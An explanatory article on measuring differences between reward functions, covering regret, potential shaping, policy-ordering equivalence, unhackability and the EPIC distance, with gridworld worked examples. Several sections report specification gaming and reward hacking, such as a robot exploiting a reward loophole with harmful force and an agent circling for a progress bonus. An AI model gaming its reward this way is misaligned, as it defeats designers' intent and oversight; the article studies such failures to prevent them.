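# How to Tell Whether Two Reward Functions Differ: Distance Metrics, Stress Tests and Their Limits

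## Reward functions and why checking them is hard

A reward function assigns a number to each thing a learning system does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the training procedure relies only on these numbers, adjusting the system's behaviour to make their total as large as it can. Engineers train walking robots, game players, driving software and chatbots this way. The person or company behind each system has some idea of what it ought to do. The target reward is the reward function that would express that idea exactly, whether or not anyone could write it down. The training procedure receives a candidate reward, which may match the target on every case somebody thought to test while rewarding the wrong thing elsewhere.

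### A robot on nine squares

A robot moves on a floor of three by three squares. It starts in the middle of the left edge, its charging station is in the middle of the right edge, and the centre square is covered in wet paint. The robot's position is the state, and its possible moves (up, down, left, right) are the actions. The dynamics are the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Every move succeeds if the floor is dry, but a step to the right might end a square lower if it is icy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, and the resulting path is a trajectory.

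Suppose the owner's target reward is 10 for stepping into the charging station, which ends the run, −4 for stepping onto the paint, and 0 for any other step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less and the return of a trajectory is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. Going straight across the paint takes two steps and returns −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. Going around by the top row takes four steps and returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the best policy under the target reward is to go around.

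Now suppose the engineer forgot the paint. Under this candidate, the straight route has a return of 9 and the detour still has 7.29, so a well-trained robot walks through the paint. The straight route's return under the target is only 5, so the owner loses 7.29 − 5 = 2.29. This loss is the regret, the return under the target that is lost because the robot followed the candidate. If the dynamics or the starting square involve chance, regret is calculated from expected returns. In notation adapted from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), the regret is G(π\*) − G(π̂), where G is the expected return under the target, π\* is an optimal policy for the target and π̂ is an optimal policy for the candidate.

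The missing −4 is a misspecification, meaning a difference between candidate and target that changes which behaviour scores highest. Many differences don't change this. If the engineer had instead doubled every number, the robot would behave exactly as the owner wished. A larger family of harmless changes, including potential shaping, can make two equivalent rewards look very different.

A candidate reward function can also rank the best policy correctly but misrank the ones below it. Every reward function ranks all policies by their expected return, and this ranking is called the policy ordering. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which only the middle of the ranking is wrong. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. These values seem reasonable, but a policy that arrives safely nine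 times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The error does no harm if the car learns to drive safely every time, but it matters a great deal if training stops short of that.

### One prompt, one response

Chatbot training fits the same scheme, but each run has only one step. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so the return is a single reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this form in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* In their setup, the language model is the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible response, and training raises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point.

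With no further steps, dynamics no longer matter, and the difficulty is the number of possible responses. The robot has nine squares and four moves, so anyone can list every step it might take. With a vocabulary of V word-pieces, each prompt has V to the power L possible responses that are L pieces long, and any check of a reward function will cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### Where rewards come from

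The oldest way to get a reward function is to write one. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe a standard simulated walking task whose reward adds bonuses for staying upright and moving forward, then subtracts a penalty for effort. Designers usually choose the weights on such terms by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that this was true of all eight driving publications whose authors described their design process. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of 24 practitioners reported doing the same. Language models have since taken over much of this tuning. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes the reward as Python code, then revises it based on the result of a training run.

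A reward function written this way fits the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in the context of the training environment. On that view, the reward written by the engineer who forgot the paint is evidence about their preferences regarding charging stations but not paint.

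The alternative is to learn the reward from people. One way is to have an expert demonstrate the task, then use an algorithm to look for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. However, many reward functions can fit the same demonstration. If a robot walks round the wet square, any penalty above 1.71 explains the detour, so penalties of 4 and 40 fit equally well.

The other main source is comparisons. People see two responses (or two trajectories) and pick the better one, which is far less work than writing a model answer. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability

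e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)),

where r is the reward. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts a neural network until the recorded choices become as probable as possible under this formula, and the finished network is a reward model. It contains no line that anyone could read off as "minus four for paint".

### Train on it and watch

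People mostly check a candidate reward function by training a policy on it and looking at what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It is appealing because behaviour is what everyone cares about in the end. But it requires a full training run for each candidate, and it can accept a bad reward function or reject a good one.

A trained policy may behave poorly because the reward is wrong or because training failed to optimise a sound reward, and the rollout looks the same either way. Booth and colleagues measured how much the choice of training algorithm matters in a small gridworld where an agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They took 107 reward functions written by experts, all of which encoded the right behaviour at least in the easier layouts, and trained agents on each with four standard algorithms. One reward led to about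 232,000 hunger-free time steps during training with one algorithm and only 107 steps with another, a gap that thirty further runs confirmed. Across all the rewards, rankings under different algorithms were at best weakly correlated, with rank correlations from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is a single toy domain, and the score counts speed of learning as well as the final result. Still, a tester using only one algorithm would have rejected rewards that worked well with another.

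Razin and colleagues took a strong language-model reward model as their ground truth and shrank the gaps between its scores without changing any rankings. The resulting candidate ordered every pair of responses correctly. Yet a 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained on it improved more slowly, as measured by the ground truth, than when trained on reward models that ordered only about six in ten pairs of its responses correctly. This happened because the training signal is weak when the responses a model is likely to give all receive nearly the same score. The paper proves that the time needed to reach a given improvement grows as the variance of those scores shrinks. In the first passes through the data, even training directly on the ground truth produced less improvement than training on an imperfect reward model. A tester who trained a model on each candidate for the same short time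 and kept the candidate that produced the most improvement would therefore have rejected the one that ranked every pair correctly.

Mistaking a bad reward for a good one is more dangerous than the reverse, because the bad reward goes into use. Gleave and colleagues give a minimal example. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The agent has learned a reward that is highest for A, then C, then B. In testing it goes to A, as it should, so watching it never reveals the problem. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

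The painted floor example works the same way. If a trolley is on the centre square during testing, the robot with the forgetful reward has to walk round it, just like a robot trained on the target, so regret is zero. Removing the trolley raises the regret to 2.29, although the reward function is unchanged. Adding randomness to the environment can also expose a fault. Gleave and colleagues show two rewards on a grid of the same size, one of which has a heavily penalised "cliff" along an edge. If every move succeeds, the same route is best under both. Once there is a real risk of slipping, the best policy for the cliff reward incurs a small penalty to stay further from the edge.

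A reward function can fail after an ordinary change to the environment. In the feeding task, Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to submit a reward function that would work wherever the food and water were. 83% of the submissions led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One expert's reward function worked in the adjacent layout, but in the opposite layout the best plan under it was to avoid thirst but stay hungry.

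Even in the right environment, watching a trained policy can fail as a check on its reward function. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors watched videos of trained policies and rated whether they had completed the task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's score on tabletop tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Contact force, for example, is hard to see on video. One robot that scratched a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the available reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, and the benchmark rewards also had faults, which may partly explain the weak correlations. On the humanoid tasks, nine policies passed the 75% mark, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

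The itch-scratcher is an example of specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole in the stated task. DeepMind (2020) attributes such cases to misspecification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Better algorithms therefore won't fix the false passes, though they may well reduce the false alarms.

### How much anyone knows about the target

Instead of training a policy and watching how it behaves, one can directly compare the rewards that the candidate and target functions assign. Later work developed this comparison into formal distances between reward functions. How well it works depends on what one can find out about the target, which varies a lot in practice.

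On a benchmark, the target reward function is a piece of code. Researchers hide it from the learning method, let the method produce a candidate, and then evaluate both on any step they like, including steps no policy would ever take. This is the cleanest setting, and most of the experimental evidence on reward distances comes from it. But it is useful mainly for testing methods, because someone who already has the code for the target seldom needs to learn it.

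More often, the target is people's own judgment, and each answer takes money or effort to collect, so evaluators have to choose which questions to ask. Muslimani and colleagues have a person rank a handful of trajectories and count how often the candidate's returns put each pair in the same order. In the feeding task, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Given such a score, 11 practitioners choosing between two rewards picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time, compared with 65% without it. The "expert" ranking in that study came from the task's own metric, so it had none of a real expert's mistakes or changes of mind. Gleave and colleagues suggest querying the target a limited number of times, fitting a proxy that is easy to query to the answers, and comparing all later candidates with the proxy. If the proxy is close to the target, a candidate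 close to the proxy can't be far from the target either.

For much of what people now train, the only available reward function is a proxy, and nobody knows how closely it matches the intended one. Razin and colleagues used a reward model as the ground truth in their experiments because having humans judge every policy would have cost too much. That is reasonable enough for a study of training speed, but it doesn't show whether the reward model agrees with the humans it replaced.

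Comparison remains useful here because a disagreement reveals an error even when nobody knows the correct reward. If two reward models prefer opposite responses to the same prompt, at least one of them departs from the target there, and the prompt is worth having a person review. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right. Gleave and colleagues propose training reward models with different techniques or data and sorting them into clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at it separately. This argument depends on the methods being independent, since ten models trained on the same comparisons will share whatever mistakes the annotators made and will cluster together anyway. Clusters also let researchers partly apply a close study of one member to its neighbours, which depends less on independence.

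Close study of that kind requires white-box access, which lets a tester inspect a function's weights, internal activations or code as well as query its outputs. With black-box access, a tester can only send in a step, or a prompt with its response, and get back a number. The rollout method and the comparisons above need only black-box access. Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box method, including their own, has predictive power only for the transitions that testing visits.

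## When two reward functions count as the same

The L2 distance works badly for comparing reward functions, even though it is the usual way to summarize their differences. It subtracts one function from the other on every possible step, squares each difference, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

The size of the difference between two rewards doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Suppose the target reward for the robot on the painted floor is 10 for reaching the charging station and −4 for stepping onto the paint. Multiplying this reward by 100 changes it by 990 on every step into the station, but it also multiplies every policy's return by 100, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the target is instead multiplied by 0.001, the result and its negative never differ by more than 0.02 on any step, yet they lead to different behavior. Under the shrunken target,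 the robot still goes around the paint to the station. Under its negative, the robot gains 0.004 each time it steps onto the paint and loses 0.01 if it reaches the station, so its best policy is to step on and off the paint forever.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that if a reward R doesn't give all policies the same return, R and cR rank policies identically for every positive c, however large the L2 distance between them. But εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders for every positive ε, however small. A 2023 study by Hong and colleagues used L2 distance to measure how far a learned reward goes wrong when the learning method makes false assumptions about human behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this choice because L2 distance doesn't measure how much an error matters.

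A useful comparison has to ignore the differences that have no bearing on how policies rank.

### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0. Every return is also multiplied by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory these amounts cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next one, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁) that the agent has just collected. After T steps, all that remains is

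γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

and γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), whatever it does afterwards.

In a small example with γ = 0.9, state A leads to B, and B leads to a goal G, where the agent stays for good. Only the step into G has a nonzero reward, which is 1, so the return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If B is then given a potential of 5 and the other states keep a potential of 0, the reward for the step from A to B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for the step from B to G becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. The return from A is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, even though the new rewards look as if the designer wanted the agent to reach B and go no further.

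A designer might instead drop the shaping and add a bonus of 1 for entering B, as a hint that the agent is on the right track. Suppose the agent can also step back from B to A. Going to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, but moving between A and B forever returns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Potential shaping prevents this because the penalty for leaving B, after discounting, cancels the reward for entering it. The step back to A gives a reward of −5, so a full loop returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.

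Engineers add hints of this kind to speed up learning, and in practice some have taught agents the wrong behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in circles because it got a bonus for making progress. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper the slides present, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known bugs to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They also proved a converse. As Gleave and colleagues put it, if anything else is added to the reward, then for some reward function and some dynamics, no policy is optimal under both the old and new rewards.

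Adding a constant c to every step is a special case of shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. This never changes which behaviour is best if runs go on forever, but it can if they end. If we add 1 to every step in the example, including the steps the agent spends sitting in G, going to the goal returns 10.9 and shuttling returns 10, so the goal is still better by 0.9. But if the run and its rewards stop at G, going to the goal returns only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while shuttling still returns 10. In a run that ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the formula above is zero only if Φ(s_T) is, so shaping is sure to be harmless only if the state where the run ends has a potential of zero.

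The remaining harmless change is S′-redistribution, where S′ is the usual symbol for a random next state. A reward can depend on the next state, but the policy chooses only the action, so its expected return depends only on the average reward over the possible next states, weighted by the dynamics. S′-redistribution is any change that preserves this average for every state and action. Suppose the robot's floor is icy, and a step to the right from the start reaches the paint 80% of the time and ends a square lower the other 20%. The target gives −4 for the paint and 0 for the slide, an average of −3.2. A reward of −3 for the paint and −4 for the slide has the same average, so it ranks every policy the same way.

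The averages match only for that amount of ice. If half of all such steps slide, the target's average becomes −2 and the altered reward's becomes −3.5. S′-redistribution also permits any reward for a step that never happens, because such a step has no weight in the average. On a dry floor, a million points for jumping straight from the start to the charging station would make no difference.

### What fixes the policy ordering

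Given fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate published this theorem in 2023, and Skalse's doctoral thesis (2025) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and an environment in which the agent can reach every state.

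Half of the proof is already done, because redistribution does not change any policy's expected return, shaping subtracts the same amount from every expected return, and scaling multiplies every expected return by c.

The other half of the argument uses a policy's visit counts, which measure how often it takes each possible step, with later steps weighted less according to the discount factor. The policy's expected return is the sum of each step's visit count times its reward, so it is a linear function of the visit counts. Because policies can randomise, their visit counts fill a solid region rather than separate points. Two linear functions can rank every point of a solid region alike only if one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant. Scaling can remove the multiplier and shaping the constant, which leaves two rewards that give every policy the same expected return.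 Skalse shows, by counting dimensions, that any two such rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution.

The same count shows how much of a reward function has no effect on how it ranks policies. A reward on the nine-square floor consists of 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 numbers, one for each combination of square, move and next square, if the charging station counts as a square that the robot never leaves. On a dry floor each move has only one possible result, so 288 of those numbers belong to steps that can't happen, and redistribution lets them take any value. Of the other 36, shaping accounts for nine, one for each square's potential, and scaling accounts for one more. The remaining 26 independent quantities determine how the reward ranks all the robot's policies, so an L2 distance over all 324 numbers mostly measures differences that don't affect the ranking.

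The theorem covers which policies rank higher, but not how quickly training finds them. Designers use shaping because it can change the speed of learning. Razin and colleagues' experiment showed that a change to the reward function can matter a lot to someone with a limited training budget, even without harming the ranking.

### Same for which purpose?

Some purposes need a weaker condition than the same policy ordering in one environment, and others need a stronger one. The weakest condition in common use is that two rewards have the same optimal policies in one environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change to a reward that meets this condition. In the procedure given in Skalse's thesis, the designer first assigns an arbitrary value to each state. The designer then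 sets the rewards so that, for each optimal action, the expected sum of the reward and γ times the next state's value equals the current state's value. For every other action the sum must be smaller, by any amount, so two rewards can meet the condition and still rank the non-optimal policies differently.

Penalties of 4 and 40 both send the robot around the wet square, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies. As long as the detour is open and training finds the best policy, the difference won't show in the robot's behavior. It will show if the top and bottom rows are blocked. With a penalty of 4, crossing the paint returns −4 + 9 = 5, which beats the return of 0 from pacing up and down the left-hand edge forever, so the robot crosses. With a penalty of 40, crossing returns −40 + 9 = −31, so the robot paces and never charges.

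The strictest condition is that two rewards have the same optimal policies under all dynamics, with the states, actions and discount factor held fixed. Scaling and shaping meet this condition and also preserve the full policy ordering in each environment. S′-redistribution doesn't meet it, because it depends on particular transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues define equivalence by scaling and shaping alone, because people who learn a reward often don't know the dynamics under which an agent will later optimize it.

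Path and Cliff, two rewards from Gleave and colleagues' cliff example, show how much these conditions can differ. They share a best route, along the middle row, only when every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to walk along the top row, away from a drop with a penalty of 4. Even on the grid without slipping, Path and Cliff don't share a policy ordering. Each reward depends only on the two squares that a step connects, and the agent can choose any of these steps, so redistribution can't explain any difference between the rewards. If the orderings matched, scaling and shaping alone would turn Path into Cliff, and the two would still agree when the agent could slip. EPIC, the distance the paper proposes, puts them 0.27 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other rewards in the paper, Sparse and Dense, look nothing alike on the grid, but Dense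 is a scaled and shaped version of Sparse, so they agree in every environment.

Which condition to use depends on how the candidate reward will be used. Sharing optimal policies is enough if training will reach the optimum and the environment will never change, which is rarely safe to assume. Matching the whole ordering of policies protects against training that stops early, and STARC metrics give a distance of zero exactly when the orderings match. Agreement under all dynamics also protects against a change of environment, but two rewards can fail this test because of steps that could never occur in the agent's actual environment.

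### Prompts, responses and the KL penalty

For a reward model that scores a chatbot's responses, one harmless change is to add a number b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, where b(x) can differ between prompts. This is potential shaping, with Φ(x) = −b(x) for the prompt and a potential of zero once the response has ended the run. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so every predicted comparison stays the same. The language model doesn't control which prompts it gets, so the change shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

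So comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine these numbers. A reward model may give 7 to a poor answer to one prompt and 3 to an excellent answer to another without being wrong about either. Two reward models may give very different raw scores across a set of prompts and still agree completely.

Scaling is another matter, because of the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point. The penalty is normally based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, and π₀(y) the probability that the original model gives to it. Then

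KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

with the sum running over all responses. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as they part. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this quantity, where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Adding b to every reward multiplies all of these terms by e^(b/β), which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one. But multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by c, which weakens the penalty if c is greater than 1.

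Suppose the original model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to over 99.99%. Without a penalty, the best policy would always give the better response, whatever the scale.

Doubling the rewards can also reverse the ranking of two policies when the KL penalty counts towards their score. A model that always gives the better response has an expected reward of 1 and a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, so it scores 0.31. The original model has no penalty and scores 0.5. With the rewards doubled, the scores are 1.31 and 1, so the first model now ranks higher. A comparison of reward models that ignores scale can therefore show whether they rank responses the same way, but not what each will produce in training with the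 same β.

Shaping is also harmless in longer tasks. For agents trained with a bonus for keeping the policy random, which is closely related to the KL penalty, Skalse proves that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the agent's choice between those actions doesn't change.

Scaling the rewards for each prompt by its own factor can change which of two policies scores higher, even without a penalty and even though the best response to each prompt stays the same. If one model gains a point on legal questions and another gains a point on equally common medical ones, they tie. Tripling the rewards for legal questions makes the first model win, although the ranking of responses to each prompt hasn't changed.

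### Rewards that never contradict each other

A designer might reasonably accept less than equivalence. The candidate could be a simpler version of the target that omits some distinctions but never reverses the target's ranking of two policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) made this idea precise. They call two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies, one reward gives the higher expected return to the first policy and the other reward gives it to the second, and unhackable if no such pair exists. An unhackable candidate may rate two policies equal where the target separates them, or the reverse, but switching to a policy that scores higher on the candidate never lowers the expected return under the target.

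Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A candidate reward function that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, provided that a policy is just a fixed list of rooms to clean. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Small changes in the rooms' true values can also matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a candidate that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same candidate is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together but scores half as much under the candidate.

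Even the good cases can fail when robots act randomly. In the earlier example, each room is worth 1 and the candidate reward leaves out the kitchen. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic with probability 0.99. The first robot earns 1 a day under both rewards. The second earns an average of 0.99 under the candidate and 1.99 under the target. A training procedure that replaced the second robot with the first would raise the average candidate reward by 0.01 a day but lower the owner's target reward by 0.99.

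Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards is equivalent, meaning that both rewards order the policies the same way. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same expected return. The result again follows from the visit counts. Each policy is a point in the solid region, and each reward divides the region around that point with a flat boundary, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. If the two boundaries tilt differently, some randomised policy lies in the wedge between them, where the return is higher under one reward and lower under the other. The wedge disappears only if the boundaries coincide everywhere.

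Considering only sensible policies doesn't help much. The result still holds for policies within any fixed margin of the candidate's optimum, and for policies that are random only a small fraction of the time, because both sets still contain a solid piece of the region. With a finite list of policies, the wedge may be empty. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a finite list, every reward has at least one non-trivial unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it, as long as the policies on the list don't all behave identically.

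Later researchers have found the condition too demanding. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" as an account of what makes a proxy reasonable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. Skalse and colleagues themselves say the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every reversal, even when the target favours complicated behaviour that training on the candidate would never come across. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters if its reward gives no credit for that. Even for a hackable pair, whether reward hacking happens depends on which policies training passes through.

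The result is still useful, because it rules out a yes-or-no test. A robot whose paint penalty is 4.001 instead of 4 fails the test, and so does one whose designer left out the penalty. Almost every candidate will disagree with its target about some pair of policies, so the practical question is how badly and how often they disagree. Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to soften the definition. One counts a reversal only if the two policies' values under the target reward differ by more than some threshold. The other counts the policies the candidate misorders, weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them, which requires an assumption about the path training will take.

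## Measuring distance without training an agent: EPIC

Scaling and shaping never change which behaviour is best, so a fair comparison can remove them from both rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a distance on this idea, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC first canonicalises each reward function, rewriting it in a standard form in which any potential shaping cancels out. It then correlates the two rewritten functions over a chosen collection of steps, and this correlation is unaffected by scale. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that can be computed without training a policy.

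### Cancelling the shaping

The canonical form of a reward function R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lowercase letters s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of the step being evaluated. The capitals S, A and S′ are random variables. The tester picks one distribution over states and another over actions, then draws S and S′ independently from the first and A from the second. E is the average over those draws.

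The formula is easier to follow with a shorthand. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

The middle terms have the form of potential shaping, with m(s) as the potential, and the last term is a constant. So the canonical form is a shaped version of R and favours the same behaviour.

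Suppose someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ whose average over states is Φ̄. The reward for the step gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and m(s), the average reward for leaving state s, gains γΦ̄ − Φ(s). The term γm(s′) therefore gains γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′), which cancels the potential of the state the agent enters. The term −m(s) gains Φ(s) − γΦ̄, which cancels the potential of the state it leaves. The remaining γ²Φ̄ − γΦ̄ is cancelled by the change in −γm̄, which is γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ because S and S′ come from the same distribution and therefore have the same average potential.

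In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical reward as the version of R in which the average reward for leaving any state is zero. With a discount factor below 1, only one reward in each family of shaped rewards has that property, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same canonical reward.

The formula does not use the dynamics. S′ is a random state, whether or not the action could lead there, so computing m(s) for the robot on the painted floor involves the reward for jumping from one wall to the other. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a step that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. But the calculation then also includes a neural network's outputs on steps that were absent from its training.

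### From correlation to distance

The second step needs a coverage distribution, the distribution of steps on which the tester compares the two canonical rewards. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between them over those steps, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent rewards have ρ = 1 and D = 0, and a reward and its negative have ρ = −1 and D = 1. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, so a distance of 0.7 means there is almost no correlation, not that a candidate is 30% right. The distance of 0.27 between the Path and Cliff rewards corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

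D is also half the L2 distance between the canonical rewards after each is standardised to mean zero and variance one over the coverage distribution. The L2 distance is no longer misleading here because canonicalisation and standardisation have removed the differences that made it so.

A strict metric is zero only between identical objects, but reward functions with completely different numbers can be equivalent. EPIC is therefore a pseudometric, which can be zero between different objects but keeps the other rules of a metric. The distance is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality: going from X to Z directly is never longer than going through Y. The formula takes a square root so that this inequality holds. If the correlation ρ is 0.5 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and −0.5 between X and Z, then using 1 − ρ as the distance would give 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, making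 the route through Y shorter than the direct one. EPIC gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.87, which satisfies the inequality.

The triangle inequality is what allows a cheap proxy to stand in for a target that is expensive to query. If the proxy R_P is within some distance ε of the target R, every candidate R̂ satisfies

D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, R_P) + ε.

If the proxy is within ε = 0.05 of the target, the triangle inequality puts a candidate 0.10 from the proxy between 0.05 and 0.15 from the target. All three distances must use the same distributions, and establishing ε still requires queries to the target.

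### Two states, two rewards

Suppose an environment has two states, 1 and 2, and a discount factor of 0.5. Rewards depend only on the states the agent leaves and enters, and all distributions are uniform. Reward A gives 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2, and reward B gives 1 for moving from state 2 to state 1. The "shaped A" column shows reward A after shaping with a potential of 2 at state 2.

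| Step | A | Shaped A | Canonical A (both versions) | B | Canonical B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 1→2 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2→1 | 0 | −2 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2→2 | 0 | −1 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.375 |

Under A, the step from state 1 to state 2 has a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.5 for leaving state 1, 0 for leaving state 2, and 0.25 overall, so the step's canonical value is 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Under shaped A, the step's reward is 2 and the corresponding averages are 1, −1.5 and −0.25, so the canonical value is 2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) − 1 − 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.375, the same as under A. Without canonicalisation, the Pearson distance between A and shaped A would be about 0.25.

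Canonical A and B each average zero over the four steps, so their correlation is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares, which is 0.1875/0.3125 = 0.6. The EPIC distance is √0.2, or about 0.447.

Yet if the agent can choose its next state freely, the best plan under either reward is to cycle between 1 and 2 forever, so an agent trained to the optimum on B loses nothing under A. The distance of 0.447 is still not quite a false alarm, because the two rewards disagree about policies that aren't optimal. Starting in state 1, an agent that crosses to 2 and stays there gets a return of 1 under A and 0 under B. Another agent, which always comes back from 2 but leaves 1 only half the time, gets 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B, so the two rewards rank these agents in opposite orders. Training to the optimum on B can also give a poor result under A if the environment changes. If state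 2 becomes a dead end, A still rewards the one crossing, but B gives no reward whatever the agent does, so an agent trained on B may never leave state 1.

The two reward functions differ in timing, since A gives its reward on the way out and B on the way back. At a discount factor of 0.9, the delay matters less, and the same calculation gives a distance of about 0.10. As the discount factor approaches 1, the distance falls to zero because the difference between the rewards becomes pure shaping.

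### What the distance promises about regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Let π\*_A and π\*_B be optimal policies for rewards A and B. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the regret under A from following π\*_B is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ (1 − γ)⁻¹ D(R_A, R_B),

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of reward A over the coverage distribution.

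K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two optimal policies do. For every step, K times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either policy takes that step at any given time. If an optimal policy sometimes takes a step that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K works and there is no bound. Uniform coverage over every combination of state, action and next state gives a K no larger than the number of combinations, which is 324 for the robot on nine squares. Leaving out steps that can't happen makes K smaller and the bound tighter.

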